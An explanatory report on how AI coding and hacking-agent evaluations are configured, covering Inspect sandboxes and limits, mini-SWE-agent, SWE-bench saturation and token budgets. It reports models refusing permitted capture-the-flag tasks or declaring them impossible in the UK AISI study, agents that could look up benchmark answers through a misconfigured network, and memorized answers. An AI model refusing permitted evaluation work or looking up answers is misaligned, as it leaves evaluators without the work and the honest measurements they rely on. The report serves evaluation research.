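The UK AI Security Institute's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes three plugins that the institute has published for sandboxing. Docker Compose suits ordinary evaluations, Kubernetes runs larger and more complex ones, and Proxmox provides full virtual machines for the most dangerous. An accompanying guide helps evaluators decide how far to restrict the model's tools, its ability to break out to the host computer and its access to networks. The institute reports that it helped the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and two research organisations,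 METR and Apollo Research, adopt the plugins for their agent evaluations.

Inspect leaves the contents of the sandbox to the evaluator. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Sandboxing*, Inspect blocks network access when it writes the Docker configuration itself. An evaluator's own configuration replaces all of Inspect's, including the line that blocks the network, and Docker allows outgoing internet connections by default. Someone who writes a configuration only to give the agent more memory could therefore give it internet access by accident. On SWE-bench, whose solutions are public on GitHub, the agent could then look up the answers.

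The default machine can also change over time. Inspect downloads it using the version label `python:3.12-bookworm`, which the publisher sometimes moves to a newer image. Evaluators who want to keep the same machine have to specify the exact image.

### Limits

Inspect can stop an attempt at any of six limits, which the UK AI Security Institute's *Setting Limits* defines as follows:

| Limit | What it counts |
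|---|---|
| Time | all time on the clock |
| Working time | time on the clock minus waiting, such as when a model provider is overloaded |
| Messages | every message in the conversation, including instructions and tool outputs |
| Turns | calls to the model |
| Tokens | all tokens, output tokens only, or a weighted mix |
| Cost | dollars, at prices the evaluator enters |

The unit of a limit matters as much as the number. The capture-the-flag agent with Python is limited to 30 messages, and the system prompt and task take up two of them. A model that calls one tool per turn adds two messages each turn, its own and the tool's output, so it gets 14 turns. A model that calls two tools per turn adds three messages each turn, so it gets about nine turns, though it makes 18 tool calls. A limit of 30 turns would give both models more than twice as many turns.

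When an attempt reaches a limit, Inspect scores whatever the agent has produced so far, nearly always as incorrect, rather than reporting an error. The log records the number of turns, the token limit and the tokens used, so a reader can tell an agent that ran out of tokens from one that gave a wrong answer.

### Repeats, errors and the log

Inspect can run each sample several times, in repetitions called epochs. The evaluator decides how many epochs to run and how to combine their scores. For example, the same ten epochs can be used to estimate either pass@1 or pass@10.

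Some of the scaffolds that HAL's team used had silently counted technical errors as wrong answers. Inspect separates the two. If a command times out or a file is missing, Inspect reports the problem to the model, which can try something else. If the connection to the sandbox fails, Inspect marks the sample as an error rather than a wrong answer. The evaluator decides how many errors to accept. The UK AI Security Institute's *Handling Errors* explains that evaluators can retry the affected samples or abandon the whole run when, say, more than 10% of all samples fail.

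Each run produces a log file containing the messages, the tool calls and their outputs, the scores and the token counts. A viewer displays the log in a web browser. Because the format is the same for every evaluation, other developers can write tools that work on any Inspect log. The UK AI Security Institute's list of extensions includes Docent, which HAL's team used to read transcripts, and Inspect Scout, a similar tool from Meridian Labs.

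Inspect also changes quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* lists eleven releases between 6 and 31 October 2026, some of which could alter scores. One fixed two scorers that had given full marks when the target answer was effectively empty. Another restored the intended order of text and images in some prompts and warned that results "may shift on rerun". Several fixes affected only one company's models. Until the end of October, a cap in Inspect could cut off long responses from Google's Gemini models. A fault that affects only some models can change a ranking even if every model runs in the same scaffold under the same limits, so published scores should include the Inspect version number.

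### Ready-made evaluations and native scaffolds

Inspect comes with *Evals*, the UK AI Security Institute's catalogue of more than 200 ready-made evaluations, including many well-known benchmarks. Several of these benchmarks have two entries, so a benchmark's name is not enough to identify a set-up. SWE-bench Verified has two separate implementations. DS-1000, a set of a thousand data-science problems, appears once as a test in which the model just writes an answer and once as a test for agents. For SWE-bench Pro, a set of 731 longer programming tasks, one version blocks access to GitHub and hides the later history of the code, where an agent might find the solution. The description of the other version mentions neither precaution.

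The scaffold doesn't have to come from Inspect either. Meridian Labs' *Inspect SWE* extension runs native scaffolds as solvers in an ordinary Inspect evaluation. It first supported Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and by May 2026 it also supported others, including Google's Gemini CLI and mini-SWE-agent. With `react()`, the agent's loop runs outside the sandbox, whereas Inspect SWE runs the whole scaffold inside it and intercepts the scaffold's calls to the model, which Inspect then sends to the provider. Inspect therefore still enforces token and time limits and logs the conversation.

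This arrangement also lets an evaluator put any model into any of these scaffolds, so GPT-5 can run in Claude Code. Researchers can then test every model in every scaffold of a chosen set without writing new code for each pairing, though they still have to pay for all the runs. Zhang and colleagues accept testing every combination as one of two designs for comparing models.

An evaluation in Claude Code also depends on settings that may not be reported with the score. Unless the evaluator names a version, Inspect SWE uses the one already in the sandbox or downloads the current stable release, so two runs a month apart may use different versions of Claude Code. According to Meridian Labs' *Claude Code*, the extension retries refusals up to three times, while `react()` does not retry them by default. Comparing the two scaffolds under their default settings therefore partly compares how they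 handle refusals.

Claude Code can also assign background work and subagents to different models. Under Inspect SWE, the model being tested does all this work unless the evaluator decides otherwise. That is sensible for measuring a model, but the resulting system may differ from the one Claude Code customers run.

### Epoch AI's version of SWE-bench Verified

Epoch AI runs all its internal evaluations in Inspect and publishes most of the logs behind a test that blocks automated scrapers. Its page on SWE-bench Verified documents the choices that Inspect left to Epoch.

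Epoch's scaffold is a simple loop with a prompt close to mini-SWE-agent's. The prompt describes the bug, the code, the tools and the token budget, and includes an instruction not to change the tests. Without this instruction, a model might rename a function throughout the code, tests included, and then fail because the scoring uses the original tests. After every turn, the scaffold shows the model how many tokens it has left.

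The model gets a shell and two editing tools, one in the style of Anthropic's interface and one in the style of OpenAI's. Epoch chose these editing tools because they are associated with the two leading interfaces for coding models and many other developers use them. Offering both should reduce the disadvantage that either company's models would have with only the other's tool, though other companies' models may not work well with either.

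The budget is 2 million uncached tokens plus 20 million cached ones. Cached tokens are mostly the earlier conversation, which the scaffold resends at every turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, turn 2 resends 1,000, turn 3 resends 2,000, and the total reaches 20 million after about 200 turns. By then the agent has used only 200,000 uncached tokens, a tenth of that limit. When an agent reaches either limit, the scaffold submits the code as it stands. Epoch has seen this happen only when something had gone badly wrong, such as an agent getting stuck in a loop.

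The agent has no network access, and Epoch deletes the code history after the bug report because it contains the human fix. Epoch also leaves out the 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its machines. Other evaluators have also left out tasks, with OpenAI using 477 for GPT-5 and Anthropic using 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Omitting Epoch's 16 tasks seems to matter little. It changes GPT-5 mini's result on SWE-bench's own bash-only leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. In theory the difference could reach 3.2 points, for a model that solved every other task and none of these. Epoch expects a far smaller effect, because 11 of the 16 tasks were each solved by at least one run on that leaderboard.

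Changes to the rest of the set-up had a much larger effect. On 12 February 2026 Epoch released version 2.0.0 of its evaluation, with a new scaffold, new environments and new token limits, and retested the most important models. The bugs to fix were the same, but Epoch says scores rose significantly. Epoch made all three changes at once and doesn't give the size of the increase for each model, so it is unclear how much each change contributed or whether some models gained more than others. Its main chart now leaves out all results from before version 2.0.0. Combining old and new scores would make some of the improvement in the set-up look like progress in the models.

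Anthropic reported that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, but Epoch ran the same model 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch attributes the gap to different evaluation settings but can't identify which ones, because reports of benchmark results often omit the prompt and the temperature (which controls how random a model's output is). Epoch publishes its own code and logs, so outsiders can check its side of the comparison.

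Researchers can also use a public record to answer questions that the original evaluators didn't ask. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) took code that five models had written in Epoch's runs and showed it to four active maintainers of three of the projects in the benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected many changes that had passed the tests, and METR could find this out without running the agents again.

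### What the UK institute found in its own logs

To test how far it can trust its own scores, the UK AI Security Institute gave nine models 71 private capture-the-flag tasks, with ten attempts at each, and studied the 6,390 transcripts. In its published account, the institute identifies the models only by code, with A1 to A4 from one developer, B1 to B5 from another, and higher numbers for newer models. All the models ran in Inspect with a ReAct agent and the same five tools. An attempt ended when the agent found the flag, filled its context window or used 2.5 million tokens.

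The main results looked unremarkable. Newer models did better, and the newest from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts.

About 30% of model B4's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in these were versions of a refusal to help. B4 usually typed the refusal into the `submit` tool as if it were the flag. The scaffold marked the answer wrong, and B4 refused again. It called the tool 60,000 times over 710 attempts, or about 85 times per attempt. The refusals were counted in the pass rate as failures to solve the puzzles, although B4 had not tried. The researchers concluded that they could not tell whether B4 could solve the tasks it had refused.

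Other models gave up less openly. A1, B2 and B3 often began a task, then stopped calling tools and either declared the task impossible or gave the user instructions. Each time, the scaffold sent its standard request to continue, which used up tokens and filled the context window with repetitive text. Under the ReAct format, a model should call a tool in every message. A2, A3 and A4 nearly did, while B1, B2 and B3 did so in fewer than 75% of their messages. The researchers think that different prompts might have raised these rates. If so, part of the gap between the two developers' models came from how the models interacted with the scaffold.

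Models also behaved differently under identical settings. The researchers set reasoning effort to "high" for every reasoning model and allowed 4,096 reasoning tokens per message. Developer A's models hardly used them, while B4 and B5 produced about as many reasoning tokens as other output tokens.

The researchers needed several methods to find these problems. They read a sample of failed attempts, measured the length and make-up of all the transcripts, searched for key phrases, and had GPT-4.1 label individual messages from ten solved and ten unsolved tasks. Judging by the labels, the newest models, A4 and B5, almost never refused. The phrase search found a standard refusal in 10% of B5's transcripts and a warning about its developer's usage policy in 31%. Both results can be right, since the search counted any transcript that contained the phrase even once, but the labels alone would have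 made B5 look almost free of the problem.

The researchers did not fix these faults and rerun the models, so the study doesn't show how much higher the scores would have been without them. They also only spot-checked the labels. Using GPT-4.1 to look for ten kinds of statement in 90 failed transcripts cost about £300, so checking all 6,390 would cost up to about £21,000. The researchers recommend that evaluators publish the results of such checks with their scores. Inspect's logs contain the information needed for these checks, but Inspect does not require evaluators to run them.

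## How does mini-SWE-agent compare models with only a shell?

The bash-only track of SWE-bench, which opened in July 2025, tests every model with the same scaffold, prompt and limits, all chosen by the benchmark's team. Inspect leaves these choices to whoever runs the evaluation. Each model attempts the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified using mini-SWE-agent, where it can read, search, change and test the code only by writing shell commands. According to the track's original page, the team created it because elaborate systems had come to dominate the main leaderboard, and the team had originally wanted to compare language models.

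### Why the team gave up its own tools

The same group had built SWE-agent a year earlier, when models depended heavily on custom tools. When Yang and colleagues removed SWE-agent's edit command, GPT-4 Turbo's score on 300 tasks fell from 18.0% to 10.3%. A badly designed tool could also lower the score. The model solved 15.7% of the tasks with no search tool, but only 12.0% with one that showed matches one at a time, as many code editors do. With that tool, the model tended to step through every match until it used up its budget or context window.

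The launch post for the new track, SWE-bench (2025), lists some habits of early-2024 models that tools had to work around. The models would rerun a failed command unchanged or assume that a command without output had never run, and they often got the spacing wrong when they edited code. Developers then trained their models specifically for agent work, and the team wanted to know how simple an agent could be and still score close to the best. With Claude Sonnet 4, mini-SWE-agent solved 65% of the tasks, compared with about 70% for most of the more elaborate agents. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved between 50% and 60%. The five-point gap is only a rough guide to how much the extra tools still helped, since some systems on the full leaderboard also make several attempts at a task and choose among them.

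### The loop

In August 2025 the SWE-bench team published a post that includes the full code of the agent class, the roughly 100 lines of Python that control an attempt. For the `kernS` bug in SymPy, the loop would run as follows:

1. The agent starts a list of messages with its instructions and the bug report.
2. It checks how many calls the attempt has made and what they have cost. On the track, an attempt ends at 250 calls or $3.
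3. It sends the whole list to the model and adds the reply to the list.
4. It searches the reply for a block marked as a shell command. If there is none, or more than one, it adds a message that explains the format and goes back to step 2.
5. It runs the command, perhaps a search for `kernS`, as a new process and stops it if it takes longer than 60 seconds.
6. It adds the output to the list, along with a code that shows whether the command succeeded, and goes back to step 2.

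To submit, the model runs a prescribed command that prints a fixed phrase and then all the changes it has made to the code. The agent checks the first line of every output for that phrase and, when it appears, submits the rest of the output as the answer. In this version of the code, if an attempt reaches a limit, the agent submits nothing, even if the bug is already fixed, whereas SWE-agent submitted whatever edits existed at that point.

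### What the model has to do for itself

When bash is the only tool, evaluators have nothing extra to install on the test machine and don't have to decide which editing commands suit which model. The model has to know the command line well enough to change a few lines in a large file, for instance with the text-replacement program `sed`, and to get Python's indentation right without a syntax checker. Working only in bash can also take more steps than necessary. *The Devil Is in the Interface (2026)* compares six ways of presenting similar capabilities to three models, using 11,700 rollouts. When the models wrote their actions as Python code, they did about as well as with bash alone but used 41.6% fewer steps and 56.3% fewer tokens, according to the study's summary.

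mini-SWE-agent also does without SWE-agent's compression of the history. The record of an attempt is therefore exactly the text the model received, which helps with debugging and with training on the records. But the model has to find what matters in a text that keeps growing, and it pays for its own long outputs at every later call. The one exception is that the agent cuts any output of 10,000 characters or more to its first and last 5,000 and advises the model to try a narrower command.

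The last simplification is that mini-SWE-agent runs each command in a separate process instead of keeping a shell session open. According to its *FAQ*, it is hard to tell when a command in an open session has finished, a bad command can kill the session, and interrupting a command can corrupt later outputs. Separate processes avoid these problems, but the model has to repeat its working directory and any settings in every command. Some models, including Claude, do this without being told. Long jobs are harder to run this way. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three models in mini-SWE-agent with its default limit of 30 seconds per command, and the agents spent part of their time waiting for jobs they had moved to the background.

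The code is minimal, but the prompt is fairly long. It recommends that the model read the relevant files, write a script that reproduces the bug, fix the code, rerun the script and test unusual cases. It also shows how to create a file, replace text and print a range of lines, and it forbids changes to the tests. The configuration switches off progress bars and the page-by-page display that would leave some commands waiting for a key press. All models get the same help, though it probably matters most to those that would not have worked this way on their own.

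### One configuration, two major releases

According to the benchmark's leaderboard page, the SWE-bench team currently uses one configuration for all models and does not tune it to raise scores, though it may make general fixes to the software and clarify the prompt. Each result includes the version number of mini-SWE-agent that produced it, so anyone can look up the exact code. A new version number doesn't always mean that the test has changed, because the package also contains other programs.

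Release 2 changed the test, and the team warns that its results are not necessarily comparable with those from release 1. In release 1, the agent extracts the command from the model's text, as in step 4 above, and a reply in the wrong format uses up a turn. In release 2, the model issues commands through its provider's tool-calling interface. This removes most formatting mistakes and may help models whose developers trained them mainly on tool calls. A higher score in release 2 could therefore come from a better model or from a more familiar way of giving commands.

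Release 1 set the temperature to 0 for every model that accepts the setting, so those models nearly always pick the most likely next token and their answers vary less between runs. Release 2 leaves the temperature unset, so each provider's default applies.

Even within one release, the same configuration can give models different settings. GPT-5 has no temperature setting, so in August 2025 it ran at its default while Claude Sonnet 4 ran at temperature 0. The shared configuration doesn't equalize reasoning effort either. The team ran GPT-5 at medium effort that month, but most leading entries in its February 2026 run used high effort.

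### From 65% to 97%

The August 2025 post compared Sonnet 4 with OpenAI's new GPT-5 family. GPT-5 scored about the same as Sonnet 4 and cost less, while Anthropic's larger Claude Opus 4 stayed in first place. GPT-5 mini scored about five points below GPT-5 at less than a fifth of the cost. Running it on all 500 tasks cost $18, or less than four cents per task. GPT-5 nano cost at most about 1.5 cents per task but solved about half as many tasks as GPT-5.

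The size of these savings depends on the step limit. Agents that solve a task usually do so quickly, while those that fail tend to continue until they reach a limit. GPT-5 gained little after 30 steps, whereas Sonnet 4 kept improving until about 100. A low limit would therefore cut costs for both models but lower Sonnet 4's score much more than GPT-5's.

By February 2026 the leading score had risen to 76.8%. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed the new run because the companies that made the models had not done the testing. Willison first wrote that the run covered 2,294 tasks, the size of the original SWE-bench, then corrected this to the 500 of SWE-bench Verified. The corrected figure is right, since the SWE-bench site lists 500 tasks for the track and all ten leading scores are multiples of 0.2%, or one task in 500. The tasks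 have limited variety, with 231 from the web framework Django and 75 from SymPy.

Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, has run the same 500 tasks with the same scaffold. Its results for the ten leading models of the February run show how closely two operators agree:

| Model | SWE-bench team | Vals AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 76.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.8% | 75.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.8% | 74.2% |
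| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.6% | 78.2% |
| GLM-5 | 72.8% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.8% | 75.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.8% | 70.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71.4% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.8% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% | 66.6% |

The scores differ by two points on average and by as much as 3.4, which is enough to change the order. The SWE-bench team found Opus 4.5 slightly better than its successor, Opus 4.6, and Vals AI found the reverse. GPT-5.2 shares fifth place in one column and is third in the other. Settings may explain some of the difference, and chance may explain the rest. Vals AI reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it keeps each provider's defaults except for the token limit, which it sets as high as possible. A lead of one or two points on this track is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another, even though both used the same scaffold.

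On 1 September 2026, the top of Vals AI's table looked like this:

| Model in mini-SWE-agent | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | $1.29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.4% | $0.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | $1.15 |

First and third place differ by only four tasks out of 500, or 0.8 points. If the tasks were a random sample of similar bugs, the standard error of a 97% score would also be about 0.8 points. The models differ much more clearly in cost, as Opus 5 costs about 13 times as much per task as DeepSeek V4 Pro.

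Vals AI also tested a few models in other scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 88.6% of the tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Anthropic's own Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 solved 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in OpenAI's Codex. For these two models, at least, the minimal scaffold did not lower the score. Opus 4.8 did cost more in mini-SWE-agent, at $1.92 per task compared with $0.67 in Claude Code.

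### Switching models in the middle of a task

The agent's whole memory is a list of messages, so any model can take over at any step. In another post, the SWE-bench team describes changing one line so that the agent chose at random between GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 before each call. Each model then continued from a history that the other had partly written.

On 50 randomly chosen tasks, the mixture solved 39, while Sonnet 4 alone solved 33 and GPT-5 alone solved 32. The team then had the two models take strict turns on all 500 tasks, and they solved 333, or 66.6%. This was also better than either model alone, but only about eight tasks more than Sonnet 4's 65%. The smaller test probably overstated the benefit, because a score on 50 tasks has a standard error of about six percentage points and this mixture was the most successful of several that the team tried. In the smaller test, adding Gemini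 2.5 Pro as a third model lowered the number solved from 39 to 33. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano together solved 20, compared with 32 for mini alone and 16 for nano alone.

At its best, the random mixture cost about 30 cents per task, roughly midway between the costs of its two models. It stopped improving after about 50 steps, much like GPT-5, perhaps because either model can end the attempt by submitting. The team found no practical use for the other combinations. But a customer could have used GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 together, an option that a ranking of single models leaves out.

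### Why the track no longer separates the best models

Part of the problem is that few of the tasks are hard. Vals AI groups them by expected completion time, and only 45 of the 500 are expected to take more than an hour. Opus 5 solved 90% of the 42 tasks in the one-to-four-hour group, and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved all 42. Vals AI has archived the benchmark because it is saturated and no longer runs new models on it.

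In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* had already argued that the remaining failures revealed little about models. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix with a different function name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention, and 5.1% had other faults.

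That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them could score at most about 84%, but Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks in September, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. The reviewers may have judged some tasks too harshly, since a model can sometimes infer what a test requires from the style of the surrounding code. Models may also have memorized the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a Django parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description did not specify. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

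To test for such memories, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash gave the fix and its line numbers for a task when told only the task's identifier. A shared scaffold can't correct for this, because one model on the track may have seen more of the answers than another.

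OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as the replacement. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and the company withdrew its recommendation. Dan and colleagues then repaired or removed 480 of the tasks and published the resulting 642 as a second version. Opus 5 in Claude Code solves 99.4% of these, so even the repaired version leaves little room for higher scores. On a subset of 51 harder tasks, the systems they tested scored from 52.9% to 98.0%.

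### Newer benchmarks with the same scaffold

SWE-Bench Pro V2 uses mini-SWE-agent only for Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Haiku 5.5 and the open-weight models. It runs the other Claude models in Claude Code and the GPT models in Codex. Its main table therefore ranks combinations of model and harness, and isn't a continuation of the bash-only track.

Several other benchmarks do run every model in mini-SWE-agent. The hardest, *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026), is by some of the scaffold's own developers. The agent is given a finished program and its documentation, but no source code, and must write a program that behaves the same way. The 200 tasks include rebuilding the database SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg. None of the nine models tested in May 2026 fully solved any task. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks.

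The models also differed greatly in how long they kept working on ProgramBench. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 475 calls per task and GPT-5.4 averaged 16, with a limit of 1,000. mini-SWE-agent lets a model submit at any point, so a model's score depends partly on how long it keeps working. GPT-5.4 might have scored higher with a scaffold that prompted it to do further checks before accepting an answer.

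DeepSWE has 113 long programming tasks in five languages. According to its dataset page, all scores on its leaderboard come from mini-SWE-agent. *RepoEviAgent (2026)* uses mini-SWE-agent to have five models explore large codebases and answer questions about them. *CrossSWE (2026)* uses version 2.4.6 to test five models on changes that span several codebases.

Tool calling is optional in release 2 of mini-SWE-agent, according to the project's description, *Mini SWE Agent*, so the version number doesn't establish how a model gave its commands. *RealSWE (2026)* ran seven models three times each in release 2. It says it chose the scaffold partly because the scaffold does not rely on providers' own tool calls, whereas the SWE-bench team's release 2 results do. The limits also vary, with *RealSWE* allowing 100 steps with no cost limit, *CrossSWE* 300 steps and $10, and *ProgramBench* 1,000 steps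 and six hours.

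## How are the budget and the environment held fixed?

The benchmarks that run models in mini-SWE-agent limit each attempt to a number of steps, dollars or hours. The choice of unit affects the comparison, because models differ in price, speed and how much they write. The machine that runs the agent's commands and the company that serves the model also affect the score.

### What $3 buys

On the bash-only track, SWE-bench stops an attempt at $3 or 250 steps. In 2025 a million output tokens cost $75 from Claude Opus 4.1 and $10 from GPT-5. If input were free, $3 would have bought 40,000 output tokens from Opus 4.1 and 300,000 from GPT-5. Spread over all 250 steps, that is 160 tokens per step for Opus 4.1 and 1,200 for GPT-5. Both models got less than this because text sent again as input also counts towards the $3 limit.

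The limit probably hurt Opus 4.1 less than this ratio suggests, since most models on the track solve a task in fewer than 50 steps if they solve it at all. But the number of tokens a dollar limit allows also changes with the price. After OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80%, the same $3 bought five times as many tokens, so the model could have scored higher without changing. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of how fast agents operate a computer, warns that its times and costs reflect conditions on the day of testing, because the providers control both.

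A customer with a fixed amount to spend may want a comparison to take price into account, but someone who wants to know which model is more capable has to remove the effect of price, usually by limiting something other than spending.

### Tokens, steps and hours

A token limit ignores price but penalizes models that write a lot. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, reports that Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. A limit of 6.5 billion would have given Sonnet 5 less than a third of the tokens it used. Companies also divide text into tokens differently. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) considers token counts incomparable across models and recommends reporting dollars per attempt and per success, along with the prices. These figures help readers compare costs, but evaluators still have to decide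 when to stop an agent.

The scaffold also affects token use. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) ran a DeepSeek model in two scaffolds and counted tokens as the provider bills them. The model used 0.35 million tokens per task in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and 1.69 million in Claude Code. A limit of one million tokens per task would have cut off many attempts in Claude Code but few in OpenCode.

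Step limits and token limits can favour different models. Terminal-Bench 3.0 reports scores of 34.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and 33.8% for Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code. Sol used about half as many tokens but took more actions. A tight token limit would therefore hurt Fable 5 more, while a tight step limit would hurt Sol more. Either limit could open a gap between these otherwise similar scores.

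How much a model can write within a time limit depends on how fast the provider generates text. In 100 minutes, a model served at 50 tokens per second can write 300,000 tokens, and one served at 150 can write 900,000, before subtracting the time commands take. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) points out that installing software, waiting for a busy server and repeating failed requests also use up the time allowed. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), which allows five hours per task, 3.8% of runs reached the limit. The rate was 4.5% with the Claude Code scaffold, 2.0% with Codex and 0.3% with OpenHands.

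Many time limits are so loose that they barely affect scores. *AlphaDiana* (2026) rescored recorded attempts at problems with checkable answers under 17 shorter limits. In 35 of 36 combinations of model, system and benchmark, at least one shorter limit kept 99% of the original accuracy.

Time limits hold the budget fixed only if organizers enforce them. In September 2025, OpenBlock Labs submitted a result that would have taken first place on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, but its agent had 30 minutes for every task, when the limit for most tasks was five. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) explains why the organizers removed the score. OpenBlock Labs reran the agent under the correct limits and still came first.

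Evaluators also have to decide what to do with unfinished work. Terminal-Bench tests whatever state the agent leaves, and *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) found that, of the timed-out attempts it graded, 11.8% passed. The August 2025 version of mini-SWE-agent submitted nothing when it reached a limit, so comparable attempts would have failed.

### How much a larger budget helps

A tight token limit can lower scores a great deal. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) had a small open model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, repair 136 short programs, four times each. It succeeded in 73.5% of runs with a loose limit of 40,000 tokens, and in 53.5% with a limit of 1,532, about enough for two attempts at a fix. The tighter limit also reduced the tokens spent per successful repair from 13,720 to 1,179.

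They also tested whether telling the model its limit helps. The success rate was 57.9% with the limit announced in the prompt and 60.7% with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, so knowing the budget seems not to have helped. Without the irrelevant sentence as a control, the announcement would have appeared to add four points. Epoch AI's scaffold shows the model its remaining tokens after every turn, and Terminal-Bench 3.0 tells agents how long they have. Both involve longer tasks and usually stronger models, so the result may not carry over to them.

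The broadest measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks in one Inspect scaffold. They tested two conditions, with five attempts per task in each. The scaffold reported whether each answer was correct in one condition and only acknowledged the answer in the other. When the history grew too long, the model summarized it and continued.

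To compare their budgets with those of published evaluations, they converted step and time limits into tokens. A limit of 250 turns on SWE-Bench Pro came to about 16 million tokens, and 3.3 hours on Terminal-Bench to about 7.3 million. These totals include resent text. The gains below start from the upper end of each published range:

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain |
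|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure is uncertain, because the test used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

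AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved scores on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. This seems to contradict the first two rows, but both results can be true if most of the improvement comes before the upper end of the usual range. In that case, an evaluator who allows 16 million tokens would miss almost none of the improvement, but could miss a lot of it by stopping at half a million, the lower end for SWE-Bench Pro.

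Letting a model submit repeatedly raised its SWE-Bench Pro score by 14.4 points on average, a larger effect than that of the last few million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its submissions was right, even when the model had no way of knowing which one, so their scores are not pass@1 scores.

Agents solve more hacking tasks when they have much larger token budgets. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens let agents solve about another 8% of the tasks. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points, so each equal gain took more tokens than the last. An average run at the 50-million limit cost about $10. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found the same logarithmic pattern, with no plateau, in two simulated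 attacks, one on a company network and one on an industrial control system.

Newer models usually gain more from a large budget. AISI estimates that with 2.5 million tokens, the best models have an 80% chance of completing a hacking task that takes a human about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the task length rises to about 14 hours. The trend in task length over the past year's models is about 60% steeper at the larger budget. Two evaluators who each give every model the same budget can therefore disagree about how far apart the models are if their budgets differ. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing scores over a range of budgets.

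Some studies find little connection between token use and success. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* found no significant correlation across nine systems, and the one that used the most tokens, DeepSeek in Claude Code, scored lowest. In *BeyondSWE* (2026), success levelled off or fell as token use rose, and many long attempts went into repeated exploration and failed repairs. These findings concern how many tokens agents chose to use. Agents that are stuck on hard tasks keep writing, so long attempts often fail, but that doesn't show that a lower limit would have been harmless. Nabi and colleagues and AISI test this more directly by comparing results at different limits.

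### Terminal-Bench, Harbor and Terminus-2

Terminal-Bench tests agents on complete jobs at the command line, such as compiling code, training a model or configuring a server. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes the four parts of each task: written instructions, a Docker container to work in, tests and a reference solution that passes them. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks.

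The same team wrote Harbor, the evaluation harness that runs the benchmark. Merrill and Shaw (2025) explain in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* that developers wanted to run thousands of containers at once in the cloud and to use the same tasks for training agents. Harbor starts a container for each attempt, runs the agent and then the tests, and records the result. According to Harbor's documentation, it supports most popular scaffolds, including Claude Code, Codex and mini-SWE-agent, and can run other benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Verified. The user chooses the benchmark, scaffold, model and cloud service in one command. HAL's evaluation harness also lets the user choose the scaffold.

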